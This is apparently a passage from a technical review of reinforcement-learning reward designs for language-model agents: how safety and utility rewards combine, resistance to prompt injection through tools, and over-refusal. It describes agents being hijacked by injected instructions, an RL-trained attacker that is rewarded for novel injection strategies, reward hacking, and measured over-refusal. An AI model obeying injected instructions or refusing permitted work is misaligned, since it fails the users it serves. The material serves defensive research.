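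GDPO also doesn't always give a non-zero update when the summed rewards are equal. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three rollouts score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero, and they say that GDPO would give non-zero advantages. That is true of each reward separately, but the two sets of normalised scores are exact opposites, so they cancel when added with equal weights. For the same reason, an agent trained with equal weights would learn nothing from a group that contains only refusals and hijacks, however many of the rollouts were hijacked.

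When failures are rare, the reward's standard deviation is small, and dividing by it magnifies a judge's mistakes as much as real failures. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for agents, proves that this kind of normalisation puts a lower limit on the noise in the update, which is inversely proportional to the reward's variance, other things being equal. The batch step can't remove this noise selectively, because it rescales every group by the same factor.

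### Experiments with GDPO

Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on tool calling. They trained two Qwen2.5 models for 100 steps on 4,000 examples, with four rollouts per question. One reward, from −3 to 3, measured how well the model's tool calls matched the reference calls. The other was 1 if the output followed the required format and 0 otherwise. The table gives results on version 3 of BFCL, the Berkeley tool-calling benchmark, as percentages averaged over five runs.

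| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | none | 17.88 | 4.74 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | GRPO | 30.18 | 76.33 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.26 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | GDPO | 32.81 | 80.66 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | none | 31.90 | 58.37 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | GRPO | 39.20 | 81.64 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | GDPO | 40.87 | 82.23 |

GDPO did better on both measures, although the gains on the 3B model were small. The correctness reward's range is six times as wide as the format reward's, so GDPO may have helped the 1.5B model partly by giving format more weight. A GRPO run with a larger format weight would have tested this, but the comparison doesn't include one.

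In the maths experiments, the model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Across three models and five benchmarks, GDPO exceeded the length limit less often than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and equally accurate in one. Its largest accuracy gain over GRPO was on AIME, a hard competition, where the smallest model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. But that model had scored 29.8% before training, and the other two models also lost accuracy on AIME with both methods. On AIME, GDPO therefore shortened answers with a smaller loss of accuracy than GRPO.

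A third set of experiments, on writing code, added a reward for programs that ran without errors. With all three rewards, programs from the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO's had fewer bugs. On the CodeContests benchmark, for example, 2.5% of GDPO's programs failed to compile or crashed, compared with 3.9% of GRPO's.

These gains did not carry over to a later comparison by Yuan and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions correctly with few tool calls. GDPO reached 86.85% accuracy and GRPO reached 87.70%. In maths, GDPO scored 50.9% and GRPO 51.0%. GDPO was slightly ahead on a smaller model. Yuan and colleagues were testing GDPO as a rival to their own method, and may have tuned it less carefully than its designers did. Still, their results suggest that separate normalisation doesn't reliably improve on a plain sum.

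Other groups have still adopted GDPO. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a search agent. *Decomposer* (Kim, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train models that turn music files into readable code, with one reward for reproducing the notes and another for readability. Raising the readability weight made the code easier to read but less faithful to the music. Developers can therefore still steer a GDPO model by changing the weights, even though the exchange rate between rewards varies from prompt to prompt.

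None of these experiments included a safety reward, though He and colleagues compared optimisers in their work on prompt injection.

### Giving one reward only when another is earned

Changing a weight may have little effect if one objective is much easier than the other. In Liu and colleagues' maths experiments, the models earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while their accuracy fell. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers on AIME by no more than 1.3 percentage points with either method. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the length limit.

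Reward gating makes one reward conditional on another. Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only when the answer was also correct, so a short wrong answer earned nothing. With the gate, the AIME accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the 55.4% it scored before training. The share of over-long answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. GRPO gained less accuracy from the gate, from 50.2% to 53.3%, and its share of over-long answers rose to 29.2%. The gate also made the weights easier to use, since lowering the length weight now steadily increased the number of long answers.

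For an agent under attack, the developer has to decide which reward should depend on the other. Liu and colleagues recommend making the easier reward conditional on the harder one. In their experiments, the harder reward (correctness) was also the more important one. This may not be true of safety and utility, because an agent can easily earn the safety reward by refusing, yet safety may have to come first.

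Suppose the developer follows the advice literally and gives the safety reward only to rollouts that pay the bill. In the original group, the totals become 2, 0, 0 and 1. The refusals get −0.90 and the hijack gets +0.30, so training reinforces paying the attacker.

The gate should instead give the utility reward only to safe rollouts. The totals are then 2, 1, 1 and 0, which give advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Under this rule, a hijacked rollout can never score above a safe one. But in a group with one safe success, one refusal and two hijacks, the refusal gets an advantage of +0.30, so the gate still encourages overcaution by reinforcing refusals on prompts where the agent often falls for the attack.

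Both sets of advantages under this gate are identical to those from a plain sum in which safety counts double. The two rules differ when a rollout obeys the attacker and also fails to pay the bill. The double-weighted sum scores that rollout below a hijack that pays the bill, while the gate scores both at zero. Yuan and colleagues criticise gating for discarding this information, which might be useful, but here a developer may prefer to discard it. If all four rollouts obey the attacker and two of them also pay the bill, a plain sum and GDPO both give those two an advantage of +1. The gate gives all four an advantage of zero, so training doesn't reinforce a hijack just because the user's task got done.

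Kim and colleagues used a harsher gate, replacing both rewards with a negative penalty when a program failed to compile. When each reward is normalised separately, a large penalty can make smaller differences in score count for little. Suppose four programs score 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 on one reward. A difference of 0.1 is then worth 0.89 in normalised advantage. If the last program fails to compile and scores −1 instead, a difference of 0.1 between two of the others is worth only 0.14. If a developer sets a large penalty for unsafe rollouts, the agent will probably learn little about quality from groups that still contain failures.

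### Stopping utility from overruling safety

Separate normalisation doesn't prevent the "advantage priority inversion" that Yuan and colleagues describe, and in the group of 16 rollouts it made the problem worse.

Their method, primary advantage policy optimisation (PAPO), requires the developer to name one objective as primary and the other as auxiliary. It normalises the two rewards separately, as GDPO does, but combines them differently. If the two advantages have the same sign, or one of them is zero, PAPO adds them with a weight α on the auxiliary one:

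$$A = A_{\text{pri}} + \alpha A_{\text{aux}}$$

If they have opposite signs, it uses

$$A = A_{\text{pri}} \left[ 1 - \tanh\left( \frac{\alpha |A_{\text{aux}}|}{|A_{\text{pri}}| + \epsilon} \right) \right]$$

where ε is a tiny constant that avoids division by zero. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 without reaching it, so the expression in brackets is always between 0 and 1. An opposing auxiliary advantage can shrink the primary one almost to nothing, but can't change its sign.

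The unsafe rollout from the earlier example had advantages of −0.5 for safety and +1.2 for utility. With α = 1, its combined advantage is about −0.008 instead of +0.7. Training no longer reinforces the unsafe behaviour, but this value alone barely discourages it.

GRPO then normalises the combined values within the group again, and the proof that PAPO respects the developer's priority accounts for this step. The combined value is positive for any rollout that does better than its group's average on the primary objective, and negative for any that does worse. Normalising subtracts the same number from every value and divides by the same positive number, so the order of the values stays the same. A rollout that is better than average on safety therefore always has a higher final value than one that is worse than average.

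Signs can still change in this last step. In the original bill example, with safety as the primary objective and α = 1, each refusal has a combined value of +0.035. The group's mean is 0.204, so the refusals end up with −0.20. The table compares the methods on both versions of the group, which each also contain one safe payment. The GDPO values are again those from before the batch step.

| Method | Refusal (two refusals, one hijack) | Hijack (two refusals, one hijack) | Refusal (one refusal, two hijacks) | Hijack (one refusal, two hijacks) |
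|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the sum | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| GDPO | −0.42 | −0.73 | −0.73 | −0.42 |
| GRPO with utility gated on safety | 0.00 | −1.41 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| PAPO | −0.20 | −1.19 | −0.13 | −0.77 |

PAPO ranks the hijacks below the refusals in both groups and still mildly discourages refusing when the agent paid the bill safely in another rollout. When no rollout in the group did so, PAPO encourages refusing. In a group of three refusals and one hijack, each refusal gets +0.58, so an agent that hasn't yet discovered how to pay the bill safely will learn to refuse.

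PAPO also ranks rollouts only against others in the same group. If all four obey the attacker, their safety advantages are all zero and PAPO passes the utility advantage through unchanged. Training then reinforces the hijacked rollouts that also paid the bill, as it does with GDPO. A developer would probably also want a gate for an agent that starts out very vulnerable.

### PAPO's results

Yuan and colleagues ran their tool-use experiments on When2Tool, a benchmark with 18 environments. The primary reward was for a correct answer and the auxiliary reward was for using few tool calls, both much less contentious goals than safety. The table gives their results for Qwen3-8B.

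| Training | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy on hard questions (%) | Tool calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.22 | 75.67 | 1.40 |
| GRPO | 87.70 | 82.22 | 0.33 |
| GDPO | 86.85 | 76.89 | 0.25 |
| PAPO with GRPO | 89.93 | 84.89 | 0.33 |
| PPO | 86.26 | 77.78 | 0.37 |
| PAPO with PPO | 88.85 | 79.56 | 0.56 |

PAPO improved on GRPO by 2.2 percentage points without using more tools. GDPO used the fewest tools but was barely better than the untrained model on hard questions, which fits the idea that an easy objective can hinder learning of a harder one. With a smaller model, PAPO reached 81.11% accuracy, compared with 75.96% for GRPO, and made slightly more tool calls.

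The PPO version combines the advantages at each token instead of once per rollout, because two objectives such as safety and utility may agree at one point in a rollout and conflict at another. Like rewards for individual tool calls, a per-token advantage gives the agent more precise feedback than a single score for the whole rollout. This version needs a value model with two outputs, one predicting each objective's future reward. Training a value model on the combined advantage would not work well, since many different pairs of scores produce the same combined number. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, adding the second output raised accuracy on tool use from 86.25% to 86.84%, and adding PAPO's rule raised it to 88.25%, so most of the improvement came from the rule.

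PAPO's gains in maths were larger but harder to interpret. When each model gave its single most likely answer, PAPO averaged 59.9% accuracy over six benchmarks, compared with 51.0% for GRPO, and more of its answers stayed within the length limit (87.6% against 81.2%). Each benchmark counted equally in the accuracy average, including two AIME sets with only 30 problems apiece. When Yuan and colleagues sampled several answers instead, PAPO kept its lead in accuracy, but only 89.9% of its answers stayed within the limit, compared with 96.9% for GRPO and 97.7% for GDPO, so it didn't beat either method on both measures.

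Their criticism of gating is also largely untested. They call GDPO a representative gating method, but the GDPO baseline they describe normalises correctness and length separately, and they mention no condition that links the two. Liu and colleagues got their best AIME results on the seven-billion-parameter model by adding such a condition.

Yuan and colleagues ran one safety test, with safety as the primary objective and helpfulness as the auxiliary one. They used LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B to compare PAPO with earlier alignment methods for models that read images and text. They report that PAPO had the best safety scores and the best or nearly the best helpfulness. The models answered prompts and called no tools, so the test doesn't show whether PAPO helps an agent resist instructions in its data. The baselines they list also don't include GDPO or GRPO, so any benefit might come from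 other differences in training.

### Weights that adjust themselves

Another family of methods still adds the rewards together but adjusts their weights automatically. *MO-GRPO* (2025) sets each reward's weight according to the variance of its values, so that every reward contributes evenly to the update. This is meant to prevent a form of reward hacking in which GRPO raises one objective at the expense of the others. The paper reports better results than GRPO on simple choice problems, machine translation and instruction following.

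MO-GRPO's results were less encouraging for agents that use tools when Li and colleagues tested it as a baseline for ParetoPO, the ranking method described earlier. On HotpotQA with a seven-billion-parameter model, MO-GRPO answered 33.1% of questions correctly with an average of 1.6 searches. A search agent trained only on accuracy scored 34.1% with 2.1 searches. Another method that rewards both accuracy and economy scored 36.6% with 1.0, and ParetoPO scored 45.2% with 0.9. Giving the rewards equal influence seems to have reduced searches without finding an especially good compromise. Li and colleagues ran these baselines to show the merits of their own method, so the comparison may understate MO-GRPO's performance.

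*DVAO* (2026) also uses variance, but in the opposite way. It gives more weight to the objectives that vary most within a group of rollouts and treats low-variance signals as noise. This is sensible if a reward is nearly constant because the model has already mastered it. The paper reports a better balance between accuracy, length and format than standard methods achieve in maths and tool use.

The same rule could be dangerous for safety, because a reward that tracks rare attacks also varies little. For illustration, suppose the weights are proportional to each reward's variance and multiply the normalised scores. In the original bill example, each refusal then gets −0.32 and the hijack −0.17, so training discourages refusing more than paying the attacker. With one refusal and two hijacks, the refusal gets −0.17 and each hijack −0.32. This rule penalises the more common failure most, unlike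 GDPO, which penalises the rarer one most. Neither accounts for which failure is worse.

*Auto-Weighted Group Relative Preference Optimization for Multi-Objective Text Generation Tasks* (Ichihara and Jinnai, 2025) introduces AW-GRPO, which adjusts the weights during training according to how much progress the model has made on each objective. Ichihara and Jinnai tested it on writing advertisements and report that it outperformed GRPO. With this method, developers don't have to guess the right weights in advance, which is hard when one objective turns out to be much easier than expected. But progress on an objective is a poor measure of its importance, and the weight on safety could fall too early, as it could with Lu and colleagues' gradient-based method.

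These three methods change the size of the terms that training adds together, so a large utility advantage can still outweigh a negative safety advantage in a single update.

A compromise is to adjust only the less important weights. *What to Edit Next* (2026) does this in a system that suggests follow-up edits to images. It normalises five rewards separately and fixes the weights for a gate, users' preferences and a measure of text quality. Only the weights for length and diversity change, up to a cap. A developer could fix an agent's safety weight in the same way, but it would still have no effect on a prompt where every rollout obeyed the attacker.

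## Rewards for answering potentially harmful requests

Even a good way of combining rewards won't teach an agent to answer carefully if the safety reward gives a bare refusal the maximum score. For potentially harmful requests, some developers therefore also score how useful a safe response is, so that offering legal context or a safer alternative earns more than "I can't help with that".

### Safe completions

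In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, an earlier paper from OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) used a language model to check each response against yes-or-no statements, for instance that it contains a short apology or judgemental language. They added the weighted results to a helpfulness score. Their ideal response to some requests was still a brief refusal.

In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe the method OpenAI used for GPT-5. They argue that teaching a model when to refuse makes its behaviour depend too much on how a request is worded. For example, OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave detailed figures when asked neutrally about igniting a firework material from a distance, but refused when the researchers asked for the same figures in slightly more suspicious words.

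Safe-completion training judges mainly the response. It begins with supervised fine-tuning. A reasoning model receives each request together with OpenAI's written policy for that type of content, and produces its reasoning and an answer. A judge discards the unsafe answers, and the model in training learns to reproduce the rest without seeing the policy. The answers take one of three forms:

- a direct answer, if the request is harmless
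- a safe completion, which gives general guidance without operational detail, if the policy restricts the subject but does not forbid it
- a refusal with a short reason and constructive alternatives, if the model can't safely answer even part of the request

Reinforcement learning follows, with the reward

$$r = h \times s$$

The safety score s runs from 0, for a severe or definite violation of the policy, to 1, for full compliance, with borderline cases in between. The helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1. A response can have a high h directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and suggesting something that serves the user's underlying goals.

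OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behaviour, which now depends on whether the response would make a harmful act materially easier instead of whether the user is seeking advice on wrongdoing. For example, the model can now give a broad overview of how car thieves commonly work. Intent still matters only when a user clearly states a plan to cause harm, in which case the model should refuse to give even general information.

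### What multiplying the two scores does

With an equally weighted sum, a thorough but harmful answer (h = 1, s = 0) and a safe but useless refusal (h = 0, s = 1) would each earn half the maximum reward, whereas the product gives both zero. The product is much like the previous section's gate, which gives credit for utility only to safe rollouts, except that safety can be partial.

An unsafe answer earns zero, not a negative score, so its reward is barely lower than that of a bare refusal. The deterrent has to come from constructive refusals, which offer good alternatives. Suppose a bare refusal has an h of 0.1, a constructive refusal has 0.6, and a detailed answer has 0.9 but a probability p of violating the policy severely. The detailed answer's expected reward is 0.9(1 − p), which is higher than the bare refusal's reward unless p is above 89%, but higher than the constructive refusal's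 only if p is below 33%. A model that didn't know how to offer good alternatives would therefore have a strong incentive to risk a violation. The supervised stage is important because it teaches the model those alternatives before reinforcement learning begins.

Partial safety scores also let helpfulness make up for a small violation. An answer with an s of 0.7 and an h of 1 earns 0.7, more than a fully compliant answer with an h of 0.6. The paper's stated aim is to maximise helpfulness while strictly adhering to the policy, but the formula contains no strict limit. However, unlike a yes-or-no safety label, graded scores reward the model for making its remaining violations milder.

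### OpenAI's results

In a controlled experiment, the researchers trained two models similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, but those two models differ in many other ways, so only the controlled experiment isolates the effect of the method.

The researchers tested the models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses to each. A reasoning model labelled each response safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4. In the controlled experiment, safe completions improved safety on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and left it about the same on clearly benign or malicious ones. Safety fell slightly on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, though the researchers think these failures were less serious. The average helpfulness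 of safe responses to malicious prompts rose by more than a point. Part of that gain is easy to get, since a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with some safety education scores 2.

Human reviewers also compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They did not see OpenAI's policy and used their own judgement.

| Comparison | Model | Responses rated safe (%) | Judged more helpful (%) |
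|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | refusal training | 87 | 30 |
| Controlled | safe completions | 90 | 53 |
| Released models | o3 | 85 | 32 |
| Released models | GPT-5 | 90 | 56 |

The remaining pairs tied on helpfulness. The reviewers' agreement with the automated ratings matters because high scores on that helpfulness scale go to the kind of response that training rewarded. Still, OpenAI designed both the method and the study.

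Safe completions also reduced the severity of the remaining failures. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses were of moderate or high severity, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled version of this test, safe completions matched refusal training on safety and raised helpfulness by about half a point.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) groups safe completions with a growing body of work on explanations and safer alternatives, but proposes making refusals more constructive without changing which requests the model refuses.

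Both scores in the OpenAI reward depend only on the prompt and the final response, so an agent could search for dangerous material several times and still earn full marks for a careful answer.

### SafeSearch's reward

SafeSearch, Zhan and colleagues' training method, adapts the idea to search agents and adds a reward for each query. They mixed the 79,168 trivia questions from their utility-only training with 12,204 instructions from the WildTeaming training set, so about 13% of the training tasks concerned safety. Each task has only one type of reward. On a trivia question, the agent earns 1 for an exact-match answer and loses 0.1 for bad formatting.

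On a safety task, a judge first scores the final output:

$$s_{\text{final}} = \begin{cases} -1.5 & \text{if the output is unsafe} \\ H & \text{if it is safe} \end{cases}$$

H is a helpfulness rating from 1 to 4 on OpenAI's scale. The same judge labels each search query safe or unsafe. A safe query has a value v of +1 and an unsafe one −3.5, and each later query counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. For a well-formatted rollout with n queries (at most three), the whole reward is

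$$r_{\text{safety}} = 0.5 \left[ s_{\text{final}} + 0.01 \sum_{t=1}^{n} 0.9^{\,t-1} v_t \right]$$

A safe answer in the wrong format loses its helpfulness credit and gets −0.1 in place of H.

The safety scale of 0.5 makes one extra point of helpfulness on a safety task worth half a correct trivia answer. No rollout earns both rewards, so a correct trivia answer can't cancel a penalty for harm in the same rollout, as it could in the examples of advantage priority inversion. The two objectives can still conflict because they train the same model parameters, so the 13% share of safety tasks also acts as a weight on the safety objective.

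Unlike OpenAI's product-based reward, this reward makes an unsafe answer worse than a bare refusal, which earns H = 1. If we ignore the tiny query term, an answer that would score 3 if safe has an expected score of 3(1 − p) − 1.5p, where p is the probability that it is unsafe. This exceeds 1 if p is below 44%, so the reward favors attempting a useful answer even at considerable risk. With a penalty of −6 instead of −1.5, the break-even risk would be 22%.

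### Scoring one rollout

Suppose an agent receives a harmful request, makes a safe query and then an unsafe one, and finishes with a safe answer that the judge rates 3 for helpfulness. The first query adds 1, and the second adds 0.9 × −3.5 = −3.15. Their sum is −2.15, which becomes −0.0215 when multiplied by the query weight of 0.01. The total reward is 0.5 × (3 − 0.0215), or about 1.489. The table compares this with other rollouts.

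| Queries | Final output | Query part of the reward | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe, unsafe | safe, helpfulness 3 | −0.011 | 1.489 |
| none | safe, helpfulness 3 | 0 | 1.500 |
| safe, safe | safe, helpfulness 3 | +0.010 | 1.510 |
| none | bare refusal | 0 | 0.500 |
| safe, unsafe | unsafe | −0.011 | −0.761 |

Replacing the unsafe query with a safe one raises the reward by about 0.02, while one more point of helpfulness raises it by 0.5, about 25 times as much. Making the final answer safe raises it by 2.25. If the agent expected an unsafe query to make its answer even slightly more helpful, the query penalty would not be enough to stop it from sending that query.

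### How so small a term could matter

One explanation is that the query reward arrives earlier than the final score. PPO gives each token its own advantage, and the query reward arrives at the token that closes the query. The final score arrives at the end of the rollout, after further searches and reasoning, so unlike the query reward, it depends on the value model learning which queries tend to lead to bad answers.

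The difference of 0.0225 between a safe and an unsafe first query is still small compared with the variation in final scores. If the value model removed most of that variation but left random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, it would take about 1,000 queries of each kind before the difference between their average advantages was as large as its standard error. A consistent signal of this size could add up over a training run, but slowly.

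The query reward could also act as a tie-breaker once most of the agent's answers are safe and similarly helpful, because the final score then no longer separates the rollouts. The effect could be strong with GRPO. Suppose four rollouts all end with a safe answer rated 3, but three begin with a safe query and the fourth with an unsafe one. The first three each receive a reward of 1.505, and the fourth receives 1.4825. GRPO normalises rewards within the group, which gives the fourth rollout an advantage of −1.73, the same as if it had failed completely. PPO does not normalise within groups of rollouts on the same prompt, so this can't directly explain the PPO results below.

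The sign of the term also affects whether the reward encourages searching. If a fraction u of an agent's queries are unsafe, the average value of a query is 1 − 4.5u, which is positive only if u is below about 22%. Above that level, the reward discourages searching in general, and below it, the agent gains a small reward per search on average, even if the search is useless. The judge's instructions raise u because they tell it to label a query unsafe when it is unsure.

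### Results and ablations

Zhan and colleagues used PPO to train a 7B Qwen agent on the full reward, then trained versions without the query reward, without the helpfulness score, and without either. Without the helpfulness score, every safe output earned 4 before scaling. The first table gives the percentage of harmful outputs on each set of harmful requests and the percentage of requests on which the agent searched.

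| Agent | Harmful, RRB | Harmful, StrongREJECT | Harmful, WildTeaming | Searched, RRB | Searched, StrongREJECT | Searched, WildTeaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility only | 32.4 | 36.3 | 87.3 | 72.8 | 68.6 | 62.5 |
| SafeSearch | 6.7 | 3.3 | 15.6 | 21.8 | 4.9 | 8.5 |
| No query reward | 10.2 | 9.5 | 23.8 | 41.9 | 27.9 | 31.5 |
| No helpfulness score | 5.8 | 6.3 | 10.1 | 31.9 | 19.9 | 12.5 |
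| Neither | 4.8 | 2.7 | 5.9 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

The second gives the average helpfulness of the safe outputs, on a scale from 1 to 4, and the percentage of ordinary questions the agent answered correctly.

| Agent | Helpfulness, RRB | Helpfulness, StrongREJECT | Helpfulness, WildTeaming | Accuracy, TriviaQA | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Accuracy, Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility only | 2.55 | 2.24 | 2.88 | 54.9 | 38.3 | 38.7 |
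| SafeSearch | 2.76 | 2.62 | 2.60 | 54.9 | 39.8 | 40.8 |
| No query reward | 2.59 | 2.36 | 2.49 | 54.7 | 37.7 | 37.3 |
| No helpfulness score | 2.19 | 1.95 | 1.84 | 54.5 | 38.5 | 37.6 |
| Neither | 2.04 | 1.83 | 1.81 | 54.6 | 37.0 | 32.3 |

Compared with utility-only training, SafeSearch cut the harmful rate by 79% on RRB, 91% on StrongREJECT and 82% on WildTeaming, and kept its accuracy on ordinary questions. It was also less harmful than the plain model with no search tool. Zhan and colleagues claim a reduction of over 70% in the conference abstract and over 90% in another version of the paper. These figures support the first claim, but this agent reached the second only on StrongREJECT.

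On WildTeaming, average helpfulness rises from 0.37 to 2.19 if unsafe outputs count as zero. Among safe outputs alone it falls from 2.88 to 2.60, but only 12.7% of the utility-only agent's outputs were safe. The gains on the other two sets are less certain. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged the same agents, the fall in harm held up but the gain in helpfulness did not.

The agent with neither extra term had the lowest harmful rates, 2.7% to 5.9%. It searched on only 1.4% to 15.3% of harmful requests, and its average helpfulness of about 1.8 to 2.0 suggests that many of its answers were little more than refusals. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that rewarding safety alone teaches an agent to refuse.

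Even this agent kept its accuracy on TriviaQA, probably because most of its training tasks were still trivia questions. Its accuracy on Bamboogle was about six points lower than the utility-only agent's. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so the difference is about eight answers and may be due to chance.

Adding the helpfulness score without the query reward improved the quality of safe answers, but harm rose to 10.2%, 9.5% and 23.8% on the three sets. Adding the query reward too lowered harm on every set and improved helpfulness and accuracy. Zhan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a request for the most effective methods of discrimination. Without the query reward, the agent searched for common methods of discrimination and recommended some. The SafeSearch agent said it would not answer the question as asked, searched for ways to combat discrimination, and described them.

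The query reward sometimes made the agent less safe. Adding it to the version without a helpfulness score raised harm on all three sets, for instance from 2.7% to 6.3% on StrongREJECT, with only small gains in helpfulness. Its effect on searching also depended on the helpfulness score. On StrongREJECT, adding the query reward increased searches from 1.4% to 19.9% of requests without the helpfulness score, but reduced them from 27.9% to 4.9% with it.

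Zhan and colleagues attribute the first change to the query reward, which they say encourages safe searches and fuller answers, with some increase in harm. That doesn't explain the second change. An agent rewarded for helpfulness may at first make enough unsafe queries to pass the 22% break-even point, and so learn to search less. The full SafeSearch agent's lead over the other agents in the helpfulness of its safe answers was largest on StrongREJECT, where it hardly searched at all. Its gains there must have come mostly from learning to write better answers from memory.

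Every positive query weight tested gave less harm and more helpful safe answers than a weight of zero, so the benefit of the query reward is less likely to be a fluke of one setting. However, all of these comparisons share the same zero-weight baseline. If that baseline came from a single unlucky training run, every other setting would look better. Larger weights also made accuracy on ordinary questions more variable.

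### Refusing ordinary requests

Zhan and colleagues tested the 7B agents for over-refusal on 300 prompts from OR-Bench, a set of requests that sound risky but are mostly acceptable. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to identify refusals.

| Agent | Refused (%) | Harmful outputs (%) | Helpfulness of safe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained agent | 5.4 | 10.7 | 3.49 |
| Utility only | 1.0 | 9.7 | 3.62 |
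| SafeSearch | 12.1 | 6.6 | 3.49 |
| No helpfulness score | 27.3 | 5.3 | 2.96 |

Removing the helpfulness score more than doubled refusals, even though the query reward remained. SafeSearch refused far less than that version, but still more than twice as often as the untrained agent and twelve times as often as the utility-only agent. The SafeSearch paper notes that many models in the original OR-Bench paper refused much more, including the Claude 3 series at over 90%. Those models are different and older, so the untrained agent is a better baseline.

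Some of the 12.1% may not be true refusals. When a user asked which harmless compounds would imitate a dangerous reaction for a video, SafeSearch replied that it would not explain how to imitate dangerous reactions, then offered safe alternatives. OR-Bench counts this as a refusal, although the reply is arguably helpful. The example also suggests that an agent rewarded for offering constructive alternatives may learn to redirect users whose requests were harmless.

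### Smaller models and other training settings

SafeSearch worked less well on the 3B Qwen model. Its harmful rate on WildTeaming's jailbreak prompts was still 48.9%, down from 88.6% with utility-only training, even though the safety training data came from the same source as the test. On more direct requests, the rate fell from 51.4% to 14.3% on RRB and from 63.5% to 15.0% on StrongREJECT. Accuracy on ordinary questions changed by no more than about 1.3 points, but the model's safe answers were no more helpful than before. A small model may not be able to recognise disguised requests reliably, or may need more than 12,204 safety examples.

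GRPO training needed the stronger KL penalty and the extra regularisation term described earlier. The researchers also lowered the safety scale from 0.5 to 0.1. If GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the scale cancels out, so this change should have had almost no effect. Developers would have to use fewer safety tasks or reduce the weight of their loss to give them less influence under GRPO. GRPO also discards the timing of the query reward, because it adds the reward to the rollout's total and gives every token the same advantage.

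The researchers varied only one constant, the query weight. They did not test other values for the penalties for unsafe outputs and queries, the discount on later queries, or the safety scale under PPO. The penalty for unsafe outputs determines how much risk an agent should take to give a useful answer.

The results may also not carry over from the agents' old copy of Wikipedia to the open web, where a harmless-looking query could return instructions for causing harm. The query would still earn +1, because the judge is given only the query's text. The agent would then have to rely on what it learned from the final-output reward to leave those instructions out of its answer.

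## Rewards for resisting instructions injected through tools

An agent that encounters an injected instruction still has a legitimate user to serve, so a defence needs to reward it both for not carrying out the attacker's task and for completing the user's task.

### What different rewards encourage

A rollout under attack can end in four ways. The table shows the reward for each ending when the rule rewards only resistance to the attacker, only completion of the user's task, or the sum of the two. The last column shows the rule in *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), where a single reward depends on both outcomes.

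| How the rollout ends | Resistance only | Completion only | Sum | CoER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's task done, attacker's task not done | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Neither task done | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Both tasks done | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Only the attacker's task done | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

As in the earlier examples, rewarding only resistance gives stopping the maximum reward, and an equally weighted sum gives stopping the same reward as doing both the user's task and the injected one. CoER's rule gives stopping a slightly negative reward and a hijack a much lower one.

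CoER's rule still encourages an agent to take large risks. If continuing with a task leads to a hijack with probability q and to a safe finish otherwise, the expected reward for continuing is 1 − 2q, which is higher than the −0.2 for stopping as long as q is below 60%. With a hijack penalty of −5, that threshold would be 20%.

He and colleagues use two yes-or-no rewards, one for each outcome, in their method RETA (reasoning-enabled task alignment). They avoid partial credit because it could reward an agent for describing an injection while carrying it out. RETA first trains a simulated attacker, then trains the defender on the attacks that worked.

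### An attacker rewarded for new strategies

Attackers trained by reinforcement learning tend to find one trick that works and repeat it. In a pilot experiment, He and colleagues added attacks from such an attacker to a defender's training data, and those attacks clustered around two templates. Training on them made familiar attacks succeed less often, but the success rate of one unseen family rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Average utility under unseen attacks fell from 44.5% to 40.8%.

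RETA's attacker therefore also earns a reward for novelty:

1. The attacker reads an agent's context and a task that it should get the agent to do, and writes an injection.
2. The software puts the injection into a tool's output, and an undefended copy of the target model finishes the rollout.
3. A small language model summarises the strategy behind the injection, for example disguising the attacker's task as part of the user's workflow.
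4. The software compares this summary with a "dictionary" of 32 known strategies and selects up to five that best account for it.
5. A judge gives a score e, from 1 to 5, for how fully those strategies explain the injection.

The novelty reward is 1 − (e − 1)/4, so an unfamiliar strategy can earn 1 (at e = 1) and a fully familiar one earns 0 (at e = 5). GDPO combines this reward with one for a successful attack and one for using the required format, normalising each separately before adding them. The weights are 0.5 for success, 0.3 for novelty and 0.2 for format.

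Every 50 training steps, the software rebuilds the dictionary and adds any successful strategy that the judge scored 1 or 2. Repeating that strategy then earns less. An unusual injection that fails can still earn the novelty reward, but only successful attacks enter the defender's training set.

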